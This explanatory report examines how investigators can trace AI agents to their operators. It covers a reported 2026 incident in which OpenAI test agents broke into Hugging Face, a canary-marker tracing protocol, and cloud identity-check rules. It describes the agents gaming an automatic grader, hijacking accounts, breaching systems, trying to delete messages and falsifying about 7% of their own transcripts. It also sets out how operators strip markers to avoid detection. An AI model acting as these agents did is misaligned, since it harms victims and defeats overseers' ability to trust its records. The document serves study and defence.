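OpenAI counted four accounts, on four outside services, that its agents got into during the incident. In two of them, the agents only read data. Most know-your-customer proposals would check identity when someone opens an account, but here the agents took over existing accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents also tried to open new accounts at Hugging Face, though OpenAI told the investigators it had seen no attempt succeed.

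Knowing the Modal customer's name would still have helped during the intrusion, because the customer could have shut the application down and handed over its logs. The machines in the last row are the only ones whose account holder, OpenAI, was also the operator. OpenAI had never hidden its identity, but it was missing from the trail because the agents worked through other people's computers.

### What outside investigators saw

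Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let the three work in its offices for six days, over three visits. They read, or had AI agents read, about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. They also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

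About 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

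Hugging Face, working mainly from its own logs and those of the relay host, had written about "the agent" in the singular, which is understandable because hundreds of agents shared that host and the same tools. A victim can therefore have enough evidence to reconstruct thousands of commands and still have a very poor idea of how many agents issued them.

Wijk and colleagues also found from the transcripts that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and some already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. Without access to the agents' reasoning, Hugging Face had correctly concluded that they were cheating on a test but had thought they wanted to steal its solutions.

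OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions about matters such as which models took part, what their instructions were and whether they hid their actions. How OpenAI had conducted its own investigation was out of scope. Because of these limits, Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account of how it discovered the link on 20 July.

The outside investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the internal model. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases marked in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies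 from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their findings.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch them lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

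The participation figures still seem fairly solid. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From this they estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their first collection had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied the fuller set after the investigators pointed out the gap.

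### Can investigators trust an agent's own transcript?

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. At least 96 transcripts showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot. They can't rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification would leave no trace in the transcript.

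The agents' reasoning shows that they were trying to deceive the automatic grader, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent's stated aim was to mislead a human investigator. The 7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how agents would behave if a malicious operator told them to cover their tracks. I expect they would falsify more and hide it more carefully.

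OpenAI writes of the same behaviour that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues, who believed they were reading the authoritative version. OpenAI's monitors may use a separate record, or the two groups may mean different things by "affecting" a log. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before the two were published, so they do not address the disagreement.

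The digests that NIST recommends for detecting altered logs don't help if an entry was false when it was written, because the file still matches its digest. An investigator can catch that kind of falsehood only by comparing the transcript with a record the agent could not influence, such as the victim's server logs or the cloud provider's network records.

Agents also tried to delete or edit messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful attempts and think it unlikely that there were any. But OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Investigators would have had firmer evidence if OpenAI had been continuously sending copies to a place the agents could not reach.

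### If OpenAI had kept quiet

If OpenAI had found the credentials on 20 July, deleted them and told nobody, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname, the logs from the relay host and the public files that HiddenLayer found. It would also have known that the only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, which an ordinary thief would have little reason to want. Together, this evidence suggests that somebody was running a hacking benchmark, and the hostname suggests that it was OpenAI. I think Hugging Face would probably have suspected OpenAI within weeks, and law enforcement, which already had Hugging Face's report, could have sought records from OpenAI and Modal.

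Even if Hugging Face had suspected OpenAI, its evidence could not have shown with much confidence whether an outside hacker had passed through OpenAI's server, an employee had misused the company's models, or a test had gone wrong. Each explanation implies a quite different kind of responsibility. OpenAI's transcripts could have shown which was true, but OpenAI would have had to hand them over, and a company that had chosen to stay silent might have deleted them first or let them expire.

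OpenAI also had a reason to stay silent, because coming forward invited questions about whether it should be prosecuted. Within two weeks, Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging the company under the main US computer crime law. But OpenAI could not know how much Hugging Face had already worked out, and being caught in a cover-up would have been worse. An obscure operator, with less of a reputation to lose and no recognisable hostname, would have had more reason to stay silent.

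OpenAI could also have stayed silent because it did not know it was involved. It discovered its part in the intrusion only because its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems and set off an alarm on 19 July. If they had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI might have had no reason to search the storage account, and would have kept waiting, as a concerned customer, for news about its data.

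OpenAI's technical report describes agents that used six exposed Hugging Face user credentials on 26 May, created a repository with them and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion. In September, CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers had found OpenAI agents hijacking user accounts and probing the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI published its account of the May activity about three months after it happened, in a report prompted by the July breach. Anyone who looked up the credentials before then would have found the names of the users they were stolen from.

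## Can an agent be traced through the company that hosts its model?

An agent can often be traced this way if it uses a hosted model, the vendor still has the text of its sessions, and nobody stole the account. The agent may use hundreds of cloud instances in a day, but every call it makes to the model carries a key tied to an account with the vendor. The hard part is finding the right session among all those the vendor is serving at the same moment. Chocron and colleagues propose a method for this that, in their tests, works very well against careless operators but much less reliably against people who know about it and try to evade it.

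### Why a vendor's record is steadier than a cloud provider's

An agent that keeps replacing its instances may leave thousands of addresses behind while using a single account with its model vendor. The vendor's log also contains the operator's instructions, which are often lost when the instance is deleted.

OpenAI keeps prompts and replies from its programming interface for up to 30 days by default, in logs that it uses to look for abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people. Account details, billing and usage statistics are a separate category. After the prompts and replies are deleted, these records may still show that an account was busy during an attack, but that is weak evidence when thousands of other accounts were busy too.

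### A campaign that the vendor noticed first

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected on its own service in mid-September. The operators gave Claude Code a target and let it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. They approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack and choosing which data to take. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the work into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually noticed the operation because the activity was sustained.

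Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The attackers had about 30 targets and got into a handful. Anthropic could connect all the intrusion attempts, while a target with only its own logs would have seen one.

However, a session's transcript is an unreliable record of what happened to the victim. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. An investigator would need the victims' logs to know which reported thefts happened. Anthropic also did not see what the attackers did without Claude. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not publish its evidence, so outsiders have to trust its attribution.

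Sometimes a vendor can identify the person and learn details that a cloud provider's creation log would not contain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces another espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, and identifies two of them as undergraduates. One was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

These investigations start when the vendor notices suspicious activity. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The retailer's price-checking agent would probably go unnoticed, because a request to open a web page looks harmless even when repeated forty thousand times. The competitor would have to tell the vendor which session to look for, but it has only an address and a list of requests.

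### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues' solution is to put something distinctive where the agent will read it. The harness passes it on to the model, so it ends up in the vendor's log beside the account. They call these markers canaries. The victim reports the incident to an authority, which could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company, and the authority then does the following:

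1. It works out what the agent reads, picks some markers at random, keeps the choice secret and places them in that content.
2. It records when the agent read the content and adds a margin on either side for delays and clock errors. It sends the markers, this time window and the minimum number of matches to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor checks every session that was active in the window and counts how many of the markers appear in the text that went into the model.
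4. The vendor ranks the sessions that reach the minimum. It can warn, slow down or suspend the account itself, or return the candidates to the authority for investigation or legal process.

In the price-checking job, the competitor could add a listing for a nonexistent sofa, with a random product code, to the page the agent opens at six o'clock. The code would then appear in the vendor's log under the freelancer's account. A clock that runs 90 seconds fast could make a cloud provider name the wrong customer, but it matters much less here because the authority only has to ask for a wider time window.

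The authority can send markers directly to an agent that accepts messages, such as a scam chatbot. Otherwise it has to guess where the agent will go next and place the markers there. This is easy if the agent returns to the same page every morning and harder if it picks a new company each week. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the markers and the search finds nothing.

Tracing may also be possible after the agent has stopped running, because Chocron and colleagues' definition of a marker covers any long piece of text the agent has already read, provided that nothing else in the window contains it. A victim could submit an unusual error message that its server sent to the intruder last week, even if the intruder's machine no longer exists. Such a search might have connected the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its own test transcripts as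 well as its customers' sessions.

### Exact strings and combinations of properties

A lexical marker is an exact sequence of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The vendor can find it with an ordinary text search unless something rewrites the text before the model sees it. This can happen by accident, when a harness summarises a page or software mistranscribes a code spoken over the phone, and a malicious operator can easily do it on purpose.

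A semantic marker is a property of the content, such as its meaning, style or structure. For example, a caller might sound angry, or a web page might read like a charity's. The property can survive rewording, and the vendor detects it with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise it. Many callers sound angry, so one marker isn't enough to identify anyone. The authority instead picks *k* properties at random from a longer list, and the vendor reports a match if a session shows at least *m* of them.

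The list can be public, because only the selection has to stay secret. Chocron and colleagues want a long list of ordinary-looking properties that are all about equally common, so that an operator cannot spot the marked content by looking for rare properties. The agent should also need these properties for its task, so that removing them somewhat interferes with that task. To build a list, they ask a language model for candidates, check how often each occurs in 500 ordinary items, and discard the rarest and most common.

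### How many innocent sessions would match?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of nine markers occurs naturally in 20% of sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an unmarked session shows at least *m* of them is

$$P = \sum_{j=m}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\; 0.8^{\,9-j}$$

| Matches required, out of 9 | Chance for one unmarked session | Expected false candidates in 100,000 sessions |
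|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.96% | 1,958 |
| 6 | 0.31% | 307 |
| 7 | 0.031% | 31 |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 0.05 |

Chocron and colleagues measured similar rates in conversations using nine markers. Searches for the wrong set of markers matched 1.9% of the time with a threshold of five markers, and unmarked conversations matched 0.20% of the time with a threshold of six. This similarity doesn't show that real markers are independent, because the 20% figure is invented.

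The figure of 31 false candidates in 100,000 sessions assumes that the markers occur independently. If each marker instead occurs in 35% of sessions in one half of the vendor's traffic and 5% in the other half, the average is still 20%, but requiring seven matches gives about 560 false candidates. Real markers do tend to occur together. For example, an angry caller is also more likely to interrupt and to mention a refund. A vendor would therefore have to measure its false-match rate on its own traffic.

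### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings, using their own data and no real vendor. For conversations, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn chats and used about 180,000 to measure false matches. For the web, they marked 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and left about 200,000 others unmarked. For hacking, an agent running on a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5-9B, attempted 15 practice break-ins. They also recorded 300 unmarked sessions of the same exercises, using half to set the detector's thresholds and half to count false matches.

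Searching for exact strings worked almost perfectly when the operator did not filter what the agent read. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking sessions. On web pages, markers in visible text were the most likely to reach the model, because harnesses often strip out the hidden parts. An ordinary text search should therefore usually be enough when the operator is careless.

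The results for semantic markers, with five in each session, were less even.

| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

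The hacking row covers only 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means the search missed one. In the web and hacking tests, the marked text was also longer than the unmarked text, which gave the detector more text to analyze and may have improved its score.

The false matches in the last column are the bigger problem. If 100,000 web sessions were active in the window, a rate of 10.6% would produce 10,600 false candidates. Requiring six matches out of seven reduces that to about 230, but the search then misses nearly a quarter of the marked pages. An abuse team could work through 230 accounts, but the list would be a poor basis for accusing anybody. An agent that returns every morning is much easier to trace. With new markers each day, an innocent account with a 0.23% chance of matching on one day has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of matching on both of two days, if the days are independent.

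### What evasion costs

A malicious operator can put a program between the agent and the vendor that rewrites everything the agent reads. General rewording, done without the published list of properties, has fairly little effect on searches. Targeted rewriting, which uses the list to change each property into a different one, defeats most searches of conversations. It works less well on web pages, because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text.

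Using more markers helps, but less than it first appears to. With nine markers in a conversation, 92% of sessions remain detectable after targeted rewriting if the vendor requires only two matches, and 47% if it requires four. A two-match threshold is hardly practical, because it falsely matched 14.2% of unmarked conversations even with five markers, and using nine creates more chances for false matches.

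The random draw involves the same trade-off. With nine markers drawn from a list of 30 and six matches required, the operator escapes by removing any four of the nine. The operator doesn't know which nine were drawn, but if it reliably removes a fixed half of the list from everything the agent reads, it will escape about 79% of the time. If the vendor requires only four matches, the operator will escape only about 21% of the time, but the vendor will get many more false candidates.

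Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion damages the agent's work. In conversations with nine markers, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In the hacking tests, it reduced the share of exercises solved from 39% to 17% with six markers, and from 31% to 9% with seven. The hacking evidence is weaker than it looks. With five markers, the agent did slightly better with rewriting, which they attribute to the small number of sessions. The rewriting program also ran on the same small model as the agent, and a better model might lose less.

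An operator who knows the list and the threshold could instead discard any input that shows too many of the properties. To be safe, the operator would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages or 43% of ordinary hacking sessions. A scammer who writes to thousands of strangers might accept that loss. It would hurt an intruder more, because they need to read the replies of one particular server.

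### Identifiers that agents carry openly

It would be simpler if agents identified themselves. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how they could. The agent's provider publishes a cryptographic key at a web address and keeps a matching private key. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website then fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.

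A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key from that address signed the message, but not who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. An operator can also abandon an address and set up another at any time. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the scheme for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The freelancer in the price-checking job is one of these. If the agent had signed its requests, the competitor could have slowed down that agent alone and used the web address to start looking for someone to contact.

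Other identifiers have similar limits. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other, uses "Agent Cards" that describe an agent and its operator. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that no third party confirms the information on a card, so a malicious operator can publish any card it chooses. Companies that sell agent software increasingly issue their own identifiers, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that each company uses its own format.

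Banks and payment companies call their version of agent identification "know your agent", after the know-your-customer rules they already follow. In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they would work on a common way to recognise trusted agents (Gordon, 2026, *‘Know your agent’*). A payment company can insist on identification because it can refuse the payment. This is harder for a public website, since turning away everyone without a signature would also turn away ordinary visitors.

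An undeclared agent may look exactly like an ordinary visitor. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, explains that some agents work inside the user's own browser or app, so a service sees the usual account and device. Loosemore therefore recommends identity checks along with safeguards on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo mistakes. These safeguards reduce the damage an unidentified agent can do, but they don't help find its operator.

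### Agents without a vendor, and accounts without an owner

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no vendor log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol, arguing that even malicious operators prefer hosted models because they are easier to use and more capable. That is plausible for a difficult intrusion but less so for harassment or password guessing, which don't need the best model. The protocol still covers open-weight models hosted by a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI.

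Stolen accounts are a more immediate problem, because a search can work correctly and still lead to a victim. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. In another case, members of a criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks. In both cases, a marker search would have identified a key's owner, not the attacker. The search would still have been useful, because the vendor could then have cancelled the key and read what the attacker was doing with it.

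Resellers hide operators too. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes Poison Claude, a service that collected free cloud credits, used them to buy access to Anthropic's models and resold it cheaply to nearly 900 active users. Tracing an agent to one of the service's accounts would still leave hundreds of possible operators. Google Cloud reports that attackers also use automated systems to register accounts in bulk. Attackers have good reason not to pay in their own names, since payments leave a trail that investigators can follow, as Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes. Some use model servers that their owners have left open on the internet. The only log of that use, if one exists, is held by the server's owner, who is also a victim.

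Even the operator can be wrong about which vendor is involved. Anthropic found a reseller whose customers thought they were buying Claude but whose service secretly sent their requests to a different model. An authority that asked only Anthropic about such an agent would find no record of it.

### Vendors that cannot or will not search

The protocol depends on the vendor answering requests honestly, but does not compel it to. A vendor might refuse, or be in a country where the authority has no influence. It might also be the developer whose agent escaped, and have reasons not to look. The authority cannot easily tell whether a vendor has failed to cooperate, because an empty result could also mean that the agent used another vendor, that its harness removed the markers, or that the log had expired.

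Some honest vendors no longer hold the text of their customers' sessions. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model because serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, and stolen credentials are hard to detect otherwise. Many business customers objected. Anthropic is now introducing a system that lets them keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans for misuse. OpenAI is testing a similar system. When it detects a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the risk's category and severity but can't see the text, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

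The same software could presumably look for markers, but the companies would have to add that function and persuade customers to allow it. Otherwise the authority would have to ask the customer, who may be the operator it is trying to find. The loss is probably smaller than it seems, at least at OpenAI, which has to approve each customer before it stops keeping their text. A customer that passes such a check, such as a bank, is easier to find by other means than somebody with a false name and a stolen card.

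### Who gets to search?

A marker search can find people as well as agents. A government could put an odd phrase in a leaked document or on an opposition website, then ask vendors which users' assistants had read it. Semantic markers are even more intrusive because the vendor has to run a classifier over every session in the window, and nearly all of those sessions belong to people unconnected to the case.

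A malicious operator could also use the search to cast suspicion on someone else. Chocron and colleagues assume that the operator cannot make an honest vendor return a false match, but the operator may not need a false match. It could copy everything its agent reads into a chat with some company's customer-service bot. The vendor would then find the markers in that company's session and accurately report a match.

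As safeguards, Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many each party can make, and keep a record for auditors. The vendor would run the search internally, so the authority wouldn't see unrelated sessions, and somebody would review each match before the vendor acted on it. The vendor would also keep every request secret from the account holder. This makes sense while a harmful agent is running, but a person whose session matched by chance may never find out, and so could not explain or object.

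## Would identity checks on cloud customers reveal who ran the agent?

Investigators can use an identity check on a cloud customer to learn who opened the account. That is often enough to find a careless operator, but a malicious one can have the account opened in someone else's name. Rules requiring these checks are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, after the rules that require banks to vet customers to fight money laundering. The US government drafted a KYC rule for cloud providers but has not put it into force, while India has had one since 2022.

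### How the US proposal came about

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which operators linked to Russia got into US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order was largely about short-lived cloud computers. Its stated reason was that foreign attackers could move to replacement machines and "destroy evidence of their prior activities" before US officials obtained anything through legal process. Foreign resellers made it easier for attackers to do this.

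The Commerce Department asked for comments that September and received 21. Some commenters predicted that the checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to get around them. According to Allison and Triolo, the effort then stalled amid industry pushback. It resumed in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the department published as a draft that January, combined the two orders.

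By then, according to Allison and Triolo, the proposal was meant to keep hackers off US clouds, stop Chinese companies from renting chips that export controls prevented them from buying, and monitor the development of the most powerful models. Only the first of these aims has much to do with finding out who ran an agent.

### What the draft would require

The draft rule covers US companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. This includes free trials, virtual machines, whole physical servers and proxy services, a common kind of relay host. A code sandbox seems to fit this definition. A serverless function is a harder case, because the customer supplies the code but does not control the operating system. A vendor that only sells access to its model would probably fall outside the rule, so the rule would add nothing to what model vendors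 know about their customers.

Providers would have to work out whether each customer is a "US person", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the country. They would verify only the others. From each foreign customer they would collect:

- a name, a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
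- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer signs in to or manages the account, with the date and time of each occasion;
- for a company, its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who hold at least 25% of it or exercise "substantial control".

The addresses on this list belong to the customer, not to the instances the customer rents. The draft does not explicitly require providers to keep the address history that links an instance to an account. A provider could delete this history after a month and still comply fully with the draft, leaving verified names that nobody can connect to the attack.

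Each provider could choose to verify customers through documents, other evidence or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. Each provider would need written procedures for when to refuse a customer it could not verify, when to allow restricted use under closer monitoring, and when to close the account. Restricted use would still be a risk with agents, since a few hours of access would be enough to run a twelve-minute job.

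Providers would keep the identity records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. They could keep a description of a passport instead of a copy. Every year they would certify to the department that their procedures were up to date and report how often they had failed to verify someone's identity. Violations could bring civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

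A US reseller would count as a provider and could adopt the larger provider's procedures by agreement. The US government has less power over foreign resellers, so the draft would let a US provider supply them only if they ran equivalent checks. The provider would have to give the department a reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed a failing. The identity records would stay with the reseller, possibly in a country where US investigators have trouble getting them.

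The department could also use "special measures" to bar or restrict customers from a particular country, or particular foreign persons with a record of misuse. Under the draft, providers would have at least 180 days to comply. These measures might discourage a reseller from tolerating abuse, but they would not help trace an attack in progress.

A provider would also have to file a report within 15 days if it knew a foreign customer was training a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The report would include the customer's identity, the amount of computation, the dates and the customer's security practices. The department would define "large" later. Running an agent on an existing model involves no training, so these reports would rarely help to trace an agent.

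Finally, a provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse. It would have to watch for and respond to warning signs such as suspicious documents, unusual activity or complaints from victims. The department would also consider whether the provider helped investigators and shared threat data with other companies. An exempt provider might catch a misbehaving agent while its machine still exists, but it might have no verified name for the customer behind an agent that it missed.

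### What the 2025 revocation removed

President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but left his own 2021 order in place. As a result, only part of the draft lost its basis.

| Duty in the draft | Order behind it | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Verify foreign customers and keep records on them | 2021 | None |
| Bar or restrict certain foreign customers | 2021 | None |
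| Make foreign resellers verify their customers | 2023 | Removes the explicit instruction |
| Report the training of large AI models | 2023 | Removes the basis |

The department might still be able to justify the duty on resellers. The 2021 order calls for procedures to verify any foreign person who acts as a "lessee or sub-lessee" of cloud services, and a reseller's customer is arguably a sub-lessee.

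Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024 and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop it. But in December 2026 Microsoft's president was still urging the US government to make cloud providers screen customers, which implies that no general duty to do so is in force. The department could try again under the surviving order. Both orders rely on a 1977 law on economic emergencies, and Allison and Triolo warned that heavy use of that law could provoke a court challenge. A statute written specifically to require customer screening would avoid this problem.

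### India's rule

India went further in directions that CERT-In (2022), the government's computer emergency response team, issued on 28 April 2022. They apply to data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which relay customers' traffic so that it appears to come from elsewhere. The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, lists what these companies must record:

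- the customer's name, validated address and contact numbers;
- the period of hire and the stated purpose;
- the internet addresses that the company allotted to the customer or that the customer used;
- the email address, internet address and time at registration;
- the customer's ownership pattern.

India requires companies to keep all this for five years after the customer leaves. The US draft would require two years, starting when the customer leaves or stops using the account.

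The Indian list includes the addresses of rented machines, but the US draft does not. The list is still poorly suited to short-lived machines, because the only time stamp it requires is for registration. If tenant A and tenant B each held an address for a few minutes on the same morning, both customers' files would list it, and neither file would have to show who held it at 10:06:30. A provider's ordinary system logs might show this. The directions require companies to keep such logs for a rolling 180 days, so a provider could still have a customer's name and list of addresses years after it had deleted the logs showing when the customer held each one.

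The directions also require computer clocks to be synchronised, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. This may help more with short-lived machines than the identity checks do, because an investigator is much less likely to get the wrong tenant's name if the victim's clock is right.

Providers found it difficult to set up validation quickly. On 27 June 2022, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave them more time to build a way of validating customers' details, and gave small businesses more time to comply with the directions generally.

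ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India in 2022 rather than keep records on customers, which would have defeated the purpose of their product. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian internet addresses from servers in Singapore and Britain, so its customers could still appear to be in India while using machines that Indian investigators could not seize.

The withdrawals show that the directions changed where some companies put their servers, but not whether the directions have helped identify attackers. That would be hard to measure because the rule applied to all providers at about the same time, leaving no comparable group without it. A count of identified attackers would also include people the police could have found through payment records.

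### Five customers

Each item in a customer's file supports a different level of attribution. A checked document identifies the account holder, sign-in addresses can give a clue to who was at the keyboard, and only the ownership questions are meant to identify a sponsor. The table applies the US draft and the Indian directions to five kinds of customer, assuming the provider follows the rules and still has the address history.

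| Customer | How far the US draft leads | How far India's directions lead |
|---|---|---|
| Honest foreign firm | Account, and the sponsor if the firm runs its own agent | The same |
| Domestic offender | Whatever the provider records by choice | Account |
| Shell company | Account, and the owners it declares | Account, and the ownership it declares |
| Hijacked account | The victim's account, with sign-in addresses as a clue to the intruder | The victim's account |
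| Customer of a lax foreign provider | Machine | Machine |

Suppose the freelancer who built the price-checking agent lives in Lisbon and the reseller is American. Under the US draft, the reseller would have the freelancer's verified name, along with an address and telephone number. The competitor could get these details through a court and soon contact the freelancer. The reseller's records would not include the retailer, because a client who commissions work neither rents the machine nor owns the freelancer's business, but the freelancer could say who the client was.

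Honest firms mostly give their real names anyway, so for them the rule would mainly make contact details more likely to be complete and current. The provider would reach a careless operator faster by forwarding the victim's complaint, which requires a working email address but no proof of identity.

The US draft would do little to identify domestic offenders. Once a provider establishes that a customer and all its owners are US persons, the draft's other requirements, including two years of record-keeping, do not apply to the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether providers should have to delete the data they had collected on these accounts. OpenAI is a US company, so its test machines would have been outside the verification rules in July 2026 if it had rented them from a US provider. The exemption also gives foreign attackers a reason to pose as Americans. An attacker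 with a stolen US identity and a matching card might avoid the stricter check, since the draft requires only "reasonable due diligence" on a claim to be American.

If the customer is a shell company, the provider may verify everything correctly and still learn little about who controls it. The company exists and its registration is genuine, but the director whose passport the provider checked may be someone paid to sign papers. The 25% threshold is easy to avoid, because five partners who each own 20% all fall below it. The test of "substantial control" should cover whoever gives the orders, but the provider has to learn who that is from the customer or from a registry that the customer filled in. The bureau asked commenters what "substantial control" should mean. The check still gives investigators a director to question and a payment to trace, which is more than they would get from a false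 name and a prepaid card. It also makes each disposable identity more expensive, but an operator who can run a hundred instances from one account needs only one identity.

An identity check cannot reveal who ran the agent if the account was hijacked, as the case of the uninvolved Modal customer in the Hugging Face incident showed. Only the sign-in records can help then. If the account holder always signs in from Lisbon and someone created forty machines at three in the morning from an IP address in another country, an investigator has a reason to doubt that the account holder was responsible and a new address to trace. An intruder who works from inside the victim's own systems, as in the campaign Google described in September, leaves no such discrepancy.

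The US draft does not cover foreign providers that run their own hardware abroad and sell to anyone who pays. The bureau also proposed to exclude foreign subsidiaries of US providers, after commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. In 2024, Allison and Triolo put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of a $180 billion world market, so a good deal of capacity was already outside American control. An operator running an agent on a hosted model needs little computing power and can use almost any small hosting company, whereas a company training a large model needs thousands of specialised chips, which few providers can supply. If the hosting company is foreign, an investigator would identify the machine and its owner and send a request, but might never get an answer.

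Of the three kinds of operator, the careless one is the easiest to find through identity checks and the least likely to have hidden. The checks would also stop some malicious operators who are lazy or in a hurry, and there may be many of those. They would have helped very little in tracing OpenAI's runaway test.

### What the checks would cost

The Commerce Department's estimate of the total cost ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate counts 25 providers and assumes that half already did most of the required work. The high estimate adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, though the department acknowledged that most would probably not be affected. The average per company is roughly $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

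The department expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take an employee an average of 20 minutes per customer. At that rate, a provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would need about 33,000 hours of work, or some 18 full-time employees, though large providers could automate much of it. The burden is trivial for a big customer, since one check covers every sandbox the account ever creates. It is much greater for a student in Nairobi who wants a free trial for an afternoon, and a provider might reasonably decide that such customers are no longer worth having.

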